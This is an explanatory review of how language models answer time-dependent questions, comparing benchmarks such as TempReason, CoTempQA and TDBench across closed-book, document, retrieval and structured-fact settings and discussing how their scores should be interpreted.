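# How language models reason about time with recalled facts, supplied facts and retrieved text

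## Ways to put a question about time to a language model

Temporal question answering means answering questions whose correct answers depend on time. The answers to "Who is the president of France?" and to questions about a footballer's club or a company's owner change over the years. *It's High Time*, a survey of the field by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), explains that, unlike ordinary question answering, the task requires a system to recognize that a question concerns time, tie phrases such as "after the war" to dates, put events in order and cope with facts that change. Such facts are common. About 48% of the qualifiers (extra details attached to facts) in Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, concern time, according to a count cited in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023).

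A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It can answer a question about time using facts from two sources. Parametric knowledge is the facts that the model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is the facts in its prompt, which may contain a whole article as well as the question.

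One claim is that language models reason less reliably over contextual knowledge than over parametric knowledge. Whether this is true depends on how experimenters supply the facts and how they define "reliably", and papers differ on both.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) defines parametric memory as the knowledge that training stores in a model's parameters. Experimenters cannot look up a fact directly in those parameters, so some researchers define parametric and contextual knowledge by the model's output instead. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines contextual knowledge as whatever part of an answer follows from the text in the prompt, and parametric knowledge as the rest of the answer.

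The output-based definition has two odd consequences. A falsehood the model makes up counts as parametric knowledge, because the prompt does not support it. And if the prompt and the weights agree, the answer counts as contextual even when the model did not use the prompt. This second problem matters a lot for questions about famous people, since a model trained on thousands of articles about a footballer may well give the same answer with or without a text in the prompt.

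Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a fact a model acquires on one task often fails to appear when a different task calls for it. Unlike a database, a language model may return a fact for one phrasing of a query but not for another, so "the model does not know this" can only mean that the model did not produce the fact when asked in a particular way.

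### Temporal facts and three kinds of question

A temporal fact is a statement that holds between two dates. Tan and colleagues write it as a quintuple $(s, r, o, t_s, t_e)$ of subject, relation, object, start time and end time. For example, (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, FC Barcelona, 2005, 2021) means that Messi played for FC Barcelona from 2005 to 2021. A fact holds at time $t$ if $t_s \le t \le t_e$.

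Gao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Generative Question Answering on Temporal Knowledge Graph Using Large Language Models*, use four-part facts with a single slot for time, rather than five-part facts. But their example, Obama's presidency, lasted from 2009 to 2016, and they need the end year to work out that "Who held the position of president after Obama?" is about the years after 2016.

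TempReason, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built by Tan and colleagues, takes its temporal facts from a copy of Wikidata dated 20 November 2022. They grouped facts that share a subject and a relation, such as all of one player's teams, and kept only groups with three or more facts. They did this because, if someone has had only one employer, a model can correctly answer "Who employed this person in year X?" while ignoring the date.

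They sort questions into three levels.

- **Time-time** questions are date arithmetic: "What is the year after 2010?" Nobody needs to know anything about the world to answer, only how calendars work. Harder versions ask for the date some number of years and months before or after a given month.
- **Time-event** questions give a time and ask what was true then: "What team did Leo Messi play for in 2010?" To write one, the experimenters take a temporal fact, pick a random time between its start and its end, and ask for the object.
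- **Event-event** questions give one event and ask for another: "What team did Leo Messi play for after Barcelona?" No date appears in the question.

Tan and colleagues point out that a model can answer an event-event question in more than one way. It can find the date of each event and compare them, or it can find a sentence that explicitly reports the move from Barcelona to Paris and answer without comparing dates. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of date reasoning than it seems.

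Other benchmarks extend the scheme. Piryani and colleagues distinguish explicit questions, which contain a date, from implicit ones such as "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?", where the model has to find the date of one event before it can look up an unrelated fact. In *Living in the Moment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) present CoTempQA, a benchmark of questions about facts that hold at the same time, such as where Sam Altman worked while Elon Musk was working for OpenAI. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate questions from all thirteen possible relations between two time intervals (before, overlapping, containing and so on), whereas earlier benchmarks typically used four to six kinds of time constraint.

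### One question in four settings

The time-event question "What team did Leo Messi play for in May 2020?" appears in the TempReason paper along with this list of Messi's clubs:

| Club | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Newell's Old Boys | 1995 | 2000 |
| FC Barcelona C | 2003 | 2004 |
| FC Barcelona Atlètic | 2004 | 2005 |
| FC Barcelona | 2005 | 2021 |
| Paris Saint-Germain | 2021 | "till now" |

The answer is FC Barcelona. Tan and colleagues divide the task into three steps. "Answer retrieval" means finding the possible answers, here the five clubs, which a model can do from memory without a search engine. "Time grounding" means attaching a start and an end to each club. "Temporal reasoning", in their narrow sense, means picking the club whose dates fit the time in the question.

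In the **closed-book setting**, the model gets only the question. To work out the answer, it has to recall the clubs and their dates from parametric knowledge, then compare those dates with May 2020. But the model may not follow these steps. If "Messi", "2020" and "Barcelona" occurred together often enough in the training text, a model could produce the right club by association without representing the years 2005 and 2021 at all. Asking for the dates as well as the club helps somewhat, and Kim and colleagues score the two separately because a model can give a correct answer and support it with wrong dates.

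Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. If the model replies "Paris Saint-Germain", it may never have learned when Messi left Barcelona, or it may have learned the date but made a mistake in the comparison. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) note this problem with their own closed-book test, which asks about successive versions of Bangladeshi customs rules. Because companies do not disclose their training data, a low score might mean that a rule was missing from that data, not that the model failed to work out which version applied.

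In the **document setting**, the prompt contains a text, which in TempReason is the Wikipedia page of the person in question. The model no longer has to remember Messi's career, but it has to find the relevant facts and their dates in the text, which is called extraction. A biography is much messier than the list above, because it mentions clubs as opponents as well as employers. It also covers Argentina's national team, which the list leaves out. Messi belonged to that team in 2020 too, so a careful reader has to decide that the answer should be a club.

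Articles do not always state dates outright. *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2023) contains an example from Elon Musk's Wikipedia page in which a reader needs three steps to work out one date from a mixture of exact dates and lengths of time. Articles can also be too long for the model's input. Tan and colleagues limited the input of the models they trained to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in this setting. A long biography exceeds that limit, so the passage about 2020 may never have reached the model. A document setting therefore provides oracle context, meaning context chosen because it is known to contain the evidence, only if somebody has checked that the evidence is there.

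In the **retrieval setting**, a search system chooses the passages that go into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tan and colleagues do not define this setting for the Messi question, but the procedure that Sobhani and colleagues use for customs rules would also work there. Their software converts each passage and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps the 40 passage vectors closest to the question's, finds the clauses they came from, and puts at most ten complete clauses in the prompt.

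This method is weak on time because it matches passages mainly by meaning. A passage about Messi's arrival in Paris in 2021 resembles "What team did Leo Messi play for in May 2020?" about as closely as a passage on his 2020 season does. If the system returns only the Paris passage, the answer is not in the prompt, and the model has to detect that it is missing or answer from its weights. In the retrieval setting, the search system must first find the right passage, and the model must then extract facts and compare dates as it does in the document setting.

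**Structured-fact setting.** The prompt contains the question and a list of clubs with their dates. Tan and colleagues call this ReasonQA. They shuffle the lines so that a club's position in the list doesn't hint at the answer, and they estimate that people would score essentially 100%. The model only has to find which of the five date ranges includes May 2020.

The list gives years without months, and 2021 falls within the spans of both Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain, so the list cannot settle a question about May 2021. It also has no club between 2000 and 2003. Other lists in TempReason include months, and then the model has to use them. One list has Hirofumi Yoshimura as mayor of Osaka until March 2019 and governor of Osaka Prefecture from April 2019, and the question is which position he held in July 2019. A model that compares only years cannot tell which of the two positions is correct.

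"Till now" can also mislead, because "now" is November 2022, the date of the Wikidata copy. Messi joined Inter Miami in 2023. If an experimenter used the same list to ask about 2024, the list would imply that he played in Paris, while a newer model would have learned in training that he played in Miami. This kind of disagreement between the prompt and what the model learned in training is called a knowledge conflict. Tan and colleagues note, however, that errors in Wikidata do little harm in this setting, because the model only has to draw the conclusion that follows from the list.

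The table shows where each step of the Messi question takes place.

| Setting | Finding the possible clubs | Attaching dates to them | Choosing the club that fits May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | recall from the weights | recall from the weights | the model |
| Document | extraction from the page | extraction from the page | the model |
| Retrieval | search, then extraction | extraction from whatever the search returned | the model |
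| Structured-fact | already in the prompt | already in the prompt | the model |

The structured-fact setting removes two of the three steps. The document setting keeps all three, with extraction in place of recall. Comparing closed-book answers with structured-fact answers changes both the source of the facts and the amount of work left to the model, so a difference between them can't be attributed to either one alone. In every setting, the model can still draw on facts stored in its weights. For a player as famous as Messi, it could answer correctly with the list in its prompt and never use the list.

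### What "open-book" means in different benchmarks

Researchers often use "open-book" for any test that adds material to the question. The trouble is that the material varies, and the two benchmarks that matter most here use the word for different things:

| What the prompt contains | TempReason, by Tan and colleagues | CoTempQA, by Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | closed-book | closed-book |
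| The question and a Wikipedia page | open-book | (not tested) |
| The question and a list of dated facts | ReasonQA | open-book |

An "open-book" score therefore refers to the document setting in TempReason and the structured-fact setting in CoTempQA. Su and colleagues note that earlier studies used Wikipedia, and say they supply structured facts to emphasize reasoning and reduce the role of extraction. The model still has to do some selecting of relevant facts, since their lists average about fourteen facts, against about five in TempReason, because they group facts by subject alone rather than by subject and relation.

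The term "open-book" has two other uses. Kim and colleagues use it for prompts that include database rows, some relevant to the question and some irrelevant, which is a structured-fact setting with distractions. *Benchmarking Temporal Reasoning and Alignment Across Chinese Dynasties* (2025) uses it for prompts that include the titles and snippets of the top ten pages from a Google search, which is a retrieval setting with very short passages.

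Other papers avoid the word but use several names for much the same thing. Sobhani and colleagues call their document setting "in-context learning" or "gold-context". *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "gold evidence" for the infobox, the summary table at the side of a Wikipedia article, and "open domain" for retrieval. An infobox is closer to a structured list than to running text, so "gold" can refer to different kinds of material in different papers.

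This vocabulary can mislead even a careful reader. Su and colleagues, citing earlier work, list among their paper's limitations that models do much worse at "context-based reasoning" than with structured facts in the prompt. This compares two forms of context, since structured facts in a prompt are also contextual knowledge. A reader who saw the remark on its own could mistake it for evidence that models reason worse over context than over parametric knowledge.

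### Three senses of "less reliable"

Even if every experimenter agreed on the settings, the claim that "models reason less reliably over context" could mean three things, and it could be true of a single model in one sense and false in another.

The simplest measure is raw accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right in each setting. It is the right measure for someone deciding whether to paste an article into a prompt. But it measures reasoning poorly, because a closed-book score mixes missing facts with faulty inference. A model that never learned about an obscure second-division player's career will fail closed-book questions about that career, however well it compares dates.

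A fairer comparison uses only facts the model knows. The experimenter first establishes that the model can supply Messi's clubs and dates from its weights, then asks the May 2020 question without any text, and then asks it again with the page or the list. Any difference in accuracy then has more to do with how the model uses the facts than with whether it has them. *IRB* (2026), a method for automatically generating tests of factual accuracy, sorts cases along these lines in one analysis. A case is "redundant" if the model has the correct fact and the search system returns correct evidence, "augmentation" if only the evidence is correct, "resilience" if only the model's own knowledge is correct, and "hopeless" if neither is. Only the redundant cases allow a like-for-like comparison between memory and context.

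If the experimenter filters by keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly closed-book, closed-book accuracy on them is 100% by construction, so the comparison can show the model doing worse with the article than from memory but never better. It is better to filter on the component facts (when did Messi join Barcelona, and when did he leave?) and save the May 2020 question for the comparison. Even then, as Elhelo and colleagues found, a model that fails to produce a date in answer to one question may have it available for another, so which facts count as known depends on the wording of the filter.

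The last sense concerns the familiarity effect, the benefit a model gets from familiar content, and it involves no closed-book test. Tighidet and colleagues ask a model the same questions about two versions of a text, one with real people, companies and dates and one with invented ones in their place. For the Messi list, the second version would have an invented player with five invented clubs and altered dates in the same order. Both prompts contain the facts and require the same reasoning, so if the model does better with the real names, its parametric knowledge must be helping it in some way.

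Tighidet and colleagues distinguish two ways familiar content might help. It might improve the reasoning itself, or it might let the model skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer, which they call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. The invented version offers a way to tell which is happening. A model that reads about an invented player at invented clubs and still answers "FC Barcelona" has taken its answer from its weights, whereas one that picks the wrong invented club has at least been working from the text.

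## The same questions with no facts, a document, or a list of facts

TempReason (2023), CoTempQA (2024) and TDBench (2025) measure the effect of supplied facts by asking the same questions with different prompts. Their scores are raw accuracy, so they include questions about facts that a model may never have learned. The scores are also dated, because almost all of the tested models came out between 2022 and 2024. Newer scores for a few of the settings appear below.

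### TempReason

Tan and colleagues built TempReason because they distrusted an earlier benchmark, TempLAMA. TempLAMA covers only 2010 to 2020, years that training text mentions often. For about 71% of its questions, the right answer is the most common answer for that subject, so a model could do well by ignoring the date and, for example, naming the club a footballer played for longest.

TempReason's test questions cover the years 998 to 2023. Tan and colleagues took ten kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as positions held and sports teams. Wikidata has far more of some kinds than others, so they kept at most 2,000 subjects for each kind. They used templates to turn the facts into questions. The test set has 5,397 time-event questions, one per fact, and 4,426 event-event questions, each of which asks for the fact immediately before or after the one it names.

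They tested ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) and FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions, without further training. Because ChatGPT cost money to use, they gave it only 200 questions per setting. They also fine-tuned (further trained) T5, a small older model, on TempReason's training questions, separately for each setting. A fourth model, TempT5, is a T5 with two extra rounds of training. In the first, it learned to restore missing names and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the second, it was penalized for answers that were true at some other time. TempT5 beat the ordinary fine-tuned T5 by at most about three points.

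Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer equals the stored one. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, by combining the share of the model's words that are right with the share of the right words that the model produced. A model that answers "Mayor of Osaka" when the right answer is "Governor of Osaka Prefecture" gets an exact match of 0 but an F1 of 57, because "of" and "Osaka" are in both. A model can therefore have an F1 well above zero while getting almost no answers exactly right. On time-event questions, the fine-tuned T5 has a closed-book F1 of 23.2 but an exact match of only 1.4.

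These are the F1 scores:

| Question type | Setting | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-event | Closed-book | 9.2 | 11.5 | 23.2 |
| Time-event | Document (Wikipedia page) | 22.5 | 16.1 | 35.2 |
| Time-event | Structured-fact (list) | 66.3 | 51.0 | 87.1 |
| Event-event | Closed-book | 10.5 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Event-event | Document (Wikipedia page) | 19.2 | 25.3 | 31.2 |
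| Event-event | Structured-fact (list) | 47.5 | 52.3 | 83.0 |

Every model did worst with the question alone and best with the list, but the page helped much less than the list. The page may not have helped ChatGPT at all on time-event questions. Its exact-match scores work out to 13 right answers out of 200 with the question alone, 17 with the page and 95 with the list, and the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance.

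The page may also have lacked the answer. Tan and colleagues matched Wikidata facts to the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and they don't report checking that each article states the fact. A perfect reader's score in this setting is therefore unknown and could be well below 100.

The list supplies dates, but it also turns the open question a closed-book model faces into a multiple-choice one. With 5,397 facts spread over 1,000 subjects, a model that picked an entry at random would be right about 18.5% of the time. ChatGPT's exact match of 47.5 is well above that, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong with every necessary fact in the prompt.

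Missing knowledge can't explain those errors. An inability to count years can't either, because ChatGPT got 99.6% right in a preliminary test of questions such as "What is the year before 2010?". Its accuracy fell to 30.5% when the questions involved months as well as years. Tan and colleagues conclude that skill at one level of temporal understanding may not carry over to another. Even a small model can learn to read the lists well, as the fine-tuned T5 did, although it was trained on about 16,000 questions in the same format.

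ChatGPT's results with the list also varied by period in a way I would not have guessed from its training data.

Its F1 was 77.8 for dates before 1900 and between 43.8 and 49.1 for each twenty-year period from 1920 to 2020, although models usually recall facts from recent decades best. This may be noise, because the 200 questions are spread over eight periods and some periods have very few.

Closed-book scores have a different weakness, because a model can get a question right while knowing nothing about its subject. The fine-tuned T5 had a closed-book exact match of 12.1 on event-event questions and only 1.4 on time-event questions, though event-event questions should be harder. Tan and colleagues traced this to questions about positions held. One asks which position Nicholas Budgen held before he was a member of the 46th Parliament of the United Kingdom. A model can get the answer by changing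 "46th" to "45th", without remembering Budgen or using any dates.

TempT5 got 51.4% of such position questions exactly right, and 0.6% of the other event-event questions. Going by those averages, position questions made up a little under a quarter of the event-event set but accounted for about 95% of the correct closed-book answers, so almost none of that score is evidence that the model remembered anyone's career.

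Errors within a single year are easier to interpret, because they occur with the list of facts in the prompt. TempT5's exact match was 80.5 when a subject had two or more possible answers in the year that the question named, and 86.9 when there was only one. For example, when asked which position Hirofumi Yoshimura held in July 2019, TempT5 answered "Mayor of Osaka", although he had left that post in March. It seems to have matched the year and ignored the month, which is a failure to reason over the supplied facts.

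Newer models do much better with the page than ChatGPT did in 2023. *AdapTime* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,000 random TempReason questions of each type. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, had an F1 of 50.8 on time-event questions, roughly three times ChatGPT's score, and 48.3 on event-event questions, roughly twice ChatGPT's. Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 33.9 and 32.7.

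Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought slightly lowered the first score, to 49.1, and slightly raised the second, to 50.4. AdapTime, which lets the model split up the question, rewrite the page as a timeline and check its own answer, scored 52.1 and 53.2.

The same model, prompted in the same way, scored 82.9 and 71.6 on the easy and hard halves of TimeQA, another set of dated questions about documents, which human annotators helped to build. One possible reason for the difference is that some TempReason pages don't contain the answer, which better reasoning could not fix. Deng and colleagues did not test the closed-book or structured-fact settings, so they provide newer scores for only one of TempReason's three conditions. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tests models including GPT-4o and o4-mini on TimeQA, giving them the question either alone or with the full text, a time-relevant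 extract or a knowledge graph (facts stored as links between entities). The extract is a useful addition because it removes most of the searching but leaves the dates in ordinary prose.

### CoTempQA

TempReason's questions mostly require a model to place one date inside one interval. Su and colleagues wanted questions about two intervals at once. They took facts of nine kinds from a Wikidata copy of September 2023 and had software compare them in pairs. Two facts overlap if the later of their start dates comes no later than the earlier of their end dates:

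$$\max(t_{s_i}, t_{s_j}) \le \min(t_{e_i}, t_{e_j})$$

For example, the physicist Klaus Fuchs worked for the Atomic Energy Research Establishment from 1946 to 1950, and the mathematician Alexander Oppenheim worked for the University of Malaya from 1949 to 1965. Their jobs overlapped from 1949 to 1950, so a template turns the pair into a question about where Oppenheim worked while Fuchs was at the Establishment. To avoid pairing unrelated facts, Su and colleagues allowed only 17 combinations of relations, such as position held and political party.

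Wikidata lists a second employer for Oppenheim in the same years, the National University of Singapore, so the full answer names both. GPT-4 named only the Singapore university. Su and colleagues' accuracy measure counts a response as correct only if it includes every right answer. They average it with an F1 score, which gives credit for each right answer named.

The 4,748 questions fall into four categories: intervals that are equal, intervals that partly overlap, one interval inside another ("during"), and a mixture. The table gives the averaged scores for GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and for people.

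| Category | Questions | GPT-4, closed-book | GPT-4, list of facts | People, list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 436 | 11.8 | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| Overlap | 653 | 12.7 | 59.4 | 92.3 |
| During | 3,096 | 16.7 | 50.1 | 84.5 |
| Mix | 563 | 6.8 | 45.0 | 92.1 |
| Overall | 4,748 | 14.5 | 54.7 | 92.8 |

The overall model scores weight each category by its number of questions. Weighting the human scores the same way gives about 88 rather than the reported 92.8, so the gap between GPT-4 and people is probably nearer 33 points than 38. The gap is large either way, and because the facts were in the prompt, it is a gap in reasoning with supplied facts.

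GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 in the closed-book setting, 16.3 to 14.5, but lower with the list of facts, 38.9 to 54.7. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4 often replied that it was uncertain where GPT-3.5 gave a direct answer. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can only help, and GPT-4 was penalized for caution that many users would want. Its lower closed-book score is therefore poor evidence that it knew less or reasoned worse.

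Many of GPT-4's errors with the list of facts were also failures to answer. Su and colleagues sorted its errors under a prompt to think step by step. In 43% of them, GPT-4 failed to find the overlap and gave no answer, while 28% were incomplete answers and 29% were wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers were very strange. For example, when asked what other position Thomas Wenski held while he was an auxiliary bishop, GPT-4 answered "Minister for Children (Denmark)".

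Su and colleagues then tried several prompts to improve GPT-4's reasoning:

| Prompt | Closed-book | List of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, or question and list | 14.5 | 54.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 13.6 | 54.1 |
| Worked examples added | 22.0 | 64.2 |
| Worked examples with written reasoning | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| Worked examples that calculate the overlap | 26.3 | 75.8 |

The last prompt has the model write down the interval in the question, write the relevant facts as intervals, and work out which of them intersect. Compared with ordinary written reasoning, this added 10.8 points with the list of facts but only 1.3 closed-book, where the model doesn't have the dates to compare.

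It is harder to explain why the worked examples raised the closed-book score from 14.5 to 22.0, since they contained no information about the people in the test questions. Perhaps they showed GPT-4 what kind of answer to give and made it less likely to refuse. If so, GPT-4 failed some of the original closed-book questions because it didn't answer, even though it had the knowledge.

Training on mathematics helped too. WizardMath-70B, a version of LLaMA-70B with extra mathematical training, scored 30.1 with the list, against 22.2 for LLaMA-70B. But it did worse on the mixed category because it tended to give one answer when the question had several.

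### TDBench

Kim and colleagues generate their questions from database tables in which every row has a start and an end date. A table's owner can declare that, at any one moment, certain columns determine another. In a table of leaders, for example, country and role determine the name, since a country has one president at a time. Software uses these rules to choose what to ask about, then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, with a condition on the dates. Running the query gives the answer, and GPT-4o translates the query into English. Kim and colleagues checked 130 of the translations by hand and found 91.5% correct.

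The thirteen kinds of date condition come from the interval algebra that the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983. Under "meet", the first interval ends exactly when the second starts. If the second interval is the four months up to 1 May 2019, the question is which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January 2019. Other conditions have several answers, or none.

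Kim and colleagues chose the rows for the structured-fact setting by rerunning the query without its date condition, so that a question about one US president retrieves all of them, and then adding random irrelevant rows. The eight models they tested did best on "equal" conditions and struggled with "contain" and "overlap", which require both a start and an end date. Some also invented answers to questions that had none. When asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, one model answered Bill Clinton, who left office that day.

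TDBench also introduces a measure called time accuracy. A model has to give both an answer and the dates that support it, and the question's date condition determines which dates are required. A question about who left office before 2000 requires an end date, while a "contain" question requires both dates and gives half credit for one. A second language model judges whether the dates are right, and it agreed with a human check 91.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a response as correct only if the answer and all the required dates are correct.

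The average score on questions about who holds a post now, built from Wikipedia data, fell 21.7 points, from 56.9 for answers alone to 35.2 on the strict measure. The drop was 7.9 points for Llama3.1-70B and 36.5 for Gemma2-27B. The average drop was 42.8 points on questions about same-sex marriage and adoption law, perhaps because a model choosing between "legal" and "illegal" can often guess correctly. Seven of the eight models correctly said that UNESCO lists the Korean dance Cheoyongmu as "inscribed", but only three gave the right year, 2009.

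The prompt asks for dates, and a response that leaves them out counts as wrong. The 21.7 points therefore include missing dates as well as invented ones, so they don't measure how often the model fabricates dates.

This matters for a comparison that Kim and colleagues don't draw. They gave the models the same Wikipedia-based questions with database rows and without them. Averaging the eight models' scores gives:

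| Questions with | Measure | Closed-book | Database rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Answer and dates | 52.0 | 40.6 |
| Several right answers | Answer and dates | 18.6 | 30.9 |
| No right answer | Answer | 26.4 | 33.9 |

On questions with one right answer, all eight models scored higher from memory than with the rows. GPT-4o scored 65.1 from memory and 43.7 with the rows, and Llama3.1-70B scored 59.4 and 33.2. This is the opposite of the pattern in TempReason and CoTempQA, and the scores are raw accuracy, so the result seems to support the claim that models reason less reliably over context.

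I don't think it carries that much weight.

With the rows in the prompt, the models named the right answer 58.0% of the time on average, which is higher than their strict closed-book score. Under the strict standard, they lost most of the points on dates, even though the dates were in the prompt. Llama3.1-70B answered 69.1% of these questions correctly but met the strict standard on only 33.2%. A model that reads an answer off a table may leave out the dates, whereas one that works from memory may write them out. Kim and colleagues don't report closed-book scores for answers alone, so their results don't show whether the rows made the answers themselves worse.

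The choice of subjects probably matters as well. Kim and colleagues chose well-known entities that most training data is likely to cover, so their closed-book models had far more relevant knowledge than ChatGPT had about TempReason's thousand subjects.

Kim and colleagues also tried a table of invented hospital patients, which no model can have learned about. With the rows in the prompt, all eight models did better on questions with several right answers than they had on the Wikipedia data, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the models' own knowledge interfered less. But all eight did worse on questions with one right answer. The medical questions differ from the Wikipedia ones in more than their names, so neither result measures the effect of familiarity alone.

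Kim and colleagues built harder questions by joining two tables. To name the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics, for example, a model has to work out the country and the date and then recall the leader. The researchers gave models these two-step questions alone, with retrieved Wikipedia passages, or with a chain-of-thought prompt containing worked examples.

| Model | Question alone | Retrieved passages | Chain of thought |
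|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.1 | 71.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4 | 67.2 | 35.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 83.8 | 73.2 | 92.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 60.1 | 67.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 77.8 | 40.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 65.2 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 50.5 | 54.5 | 70.2 |

Retrieval helped four models and hurt four, and the losses were larger than the gains. Chain of thought helped six. The retrieved passages were often about the wrong time. For a question about the 7th Winter Olympics, held in 1956, the search returned an article on the 1964 games, and for the 4th Summer Olympics it returned a general article on the Olympics. In a separate analysis of single-step questions, the search found a passage containing the answer 67% of the time for "after" conditions but 14% for "during" and "overlap".

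Retrieval lowered the strict score of all eight models on single-step questions with one right answer. Kim and colleagues observed that when the passages lacked the answer, models tended to reply "no answer" instead of answering from recalled facts. This tendency raised most models' scores on questions that really had no answer.

GPT-4 named the right leader for 88.4% of the two-step questions without any help, and the 67.2 in the table is its strict score. The worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt all state when the games took place, so they may have taught GPT-4 to include dates more than they improved its reasoning. A variant called Time-CoT, which has the model write out a timeline of leaders first, did about as well overall as chain of thought, scoring 93.9 with GPT-4 but only 15.2 with GPT-3.5. One of its worked examples contradicts itself by dating Roh Tae-woo's presidency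 of South Korea from 1989 and then naming him as the president in 1988.

### Why a closed-book failure is hard to interpret

In TempReason and CoTempQA, a list of relevant dated facts raised raw accuracy by tens of points for nearly every model evaluated on both tests, but TempReason's document setting gave a much smaller benefit. These results are good evidence of the value of supplied facts, and they apply directly to choosing what to put in a prompt.

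These results give much weaker evidence about whether a model reasons better from memory or from text, because a model can get a closed-book question wrong either by not knowing a fact or by comparing the facts incorrectly. Su and colleagues argue that their subjects are prominent enough for the training data to cover them well, so they treat low closed-book scores as a sign that models need better reasoning about simultaneous events. But they never asked the models for the individual facts, and their scores suggest a different explanation.

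If bad comparisons caused most of GPT-4's closed-book errors, it should have done best on the "equal" questions, which have the easiest comparisons, judging by its score of 92.7 with the list. Closed-book, it scored 11.8 on them, lower than its 16.7 on "during" questions, where it scored only 50.1 with the list. The difficulty of the comparison had little to do with how well GPT-4 did from memory, so missing facts and refusals are more likely causes. This isn't conclusive, because the categories cover different people. The example that Su and colleagues give of an "equal" question concerns two church titles that one bishop received on the same day, and few texts are likely to mention both.

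Better models still have this problem. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), which uses a different set of dated questions, reports closed-book scores of 25.0 or lower for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at both high and low reasoning effort. The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, so these scores, too, combine gaps in knowledge, errors and refusals.

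## Experiments that change the form of the supplied facts

On TempReason, a list of dated facts raised scores far more than a Wikipedia page did. This may be because the model didn't have to extract the facts from an article. But a list is also much shorter than an article, contains little irrelevant information and always includes the answer, which could also explain the higher scores.

Apart from a few closed-book scores near the end, the results below are raw accuracy with the facts in the prompt. They show how accuracy changes with the form of those facts, but not whether a model would do better or worse from memory. The models date from 2022 to 2025, so the differences between conditions matter more than the scores themselves.

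### What a model has to do with prose

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Unlocking Temporal Question Answering for Large Language Models with Tailor-Made Reasoning Logic*. The footballer Eric Cantona's time at Leeds United takes up one line in a list, but a reader of an article may need three sentences, which can be far apart, to work it out. These give his date of birth (24 May 1966), his age when he joined Leeds (26) and the date he left for Manchester United (26 November 1992).

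Turning these into a start date and an end date takes some arithmetic, so extraction already involves reasoning about time, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. In the worked example by Li and colleagues, Cantona is at Leeds from 1 January 1992, when he was still 25, but the three sentences imply that he joined no earlier than his birthday in May.

Models of the time were unreliable at date arithmetic even without an article to read. In *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro got between 59% and 76% of questions right when asked to add an interval to a date or subtract one. None got more than 16% right when asked for the time between two dates, though about a fifth to a quarter of GPT-4's and Gemini's wrong answers were within a day of the correct one.

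### TimeBench's evidence for the extraction explanation

*TIMEBENCH* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) brought together ten existing tests of temporal reasoning. Among them, TimeQA comes with Wikipedia paragraphs, and for TempReason the researchers supplied lists of dated facts.

They shortened the TimeQA texts by keeping, for each question, only the article's opening paragraph, every paragraph containing the answer and one irrelevant paragraph. They then sampled 500 easy and 500 hard questions whose shortened texts had fewer than 650 tokens. Easy questions tend to name a time directly, while hard ones use less direct expressions, such as "early 1980s". They also took 839 time-event questions and 1,037 event-event questions from TempReason.

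The scores below come from prompts that included a few worked examples.

| | TimeQA, easy (text) | TimeQA, hard (text) | TempReason, time-event (list) | TempReason, event-event (list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 91.1 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 51.0 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.1 | 48.4 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.7 | 48.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 45.3 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

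Chu and colleagues conclude that language models are good at reasoning with facts but poor at extracting them. The human scores give this some support. People did two to six points worse on TimeQA than on TempReason, whereas GPT-4 did 19 to 45 points worse. But the human scores come from the papers that introduced each benchmark, so they involve different people and, for TimeQA, probably longer texts.

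The researchers also read 100 predictions per task from each of three models. On the event tasks, which include TimeQA and TempReason, they found many reasoning errors. In about 30% of the errors, the model gave no answer, which the researchers take as a sign that models struggle to find dated facts in a text.

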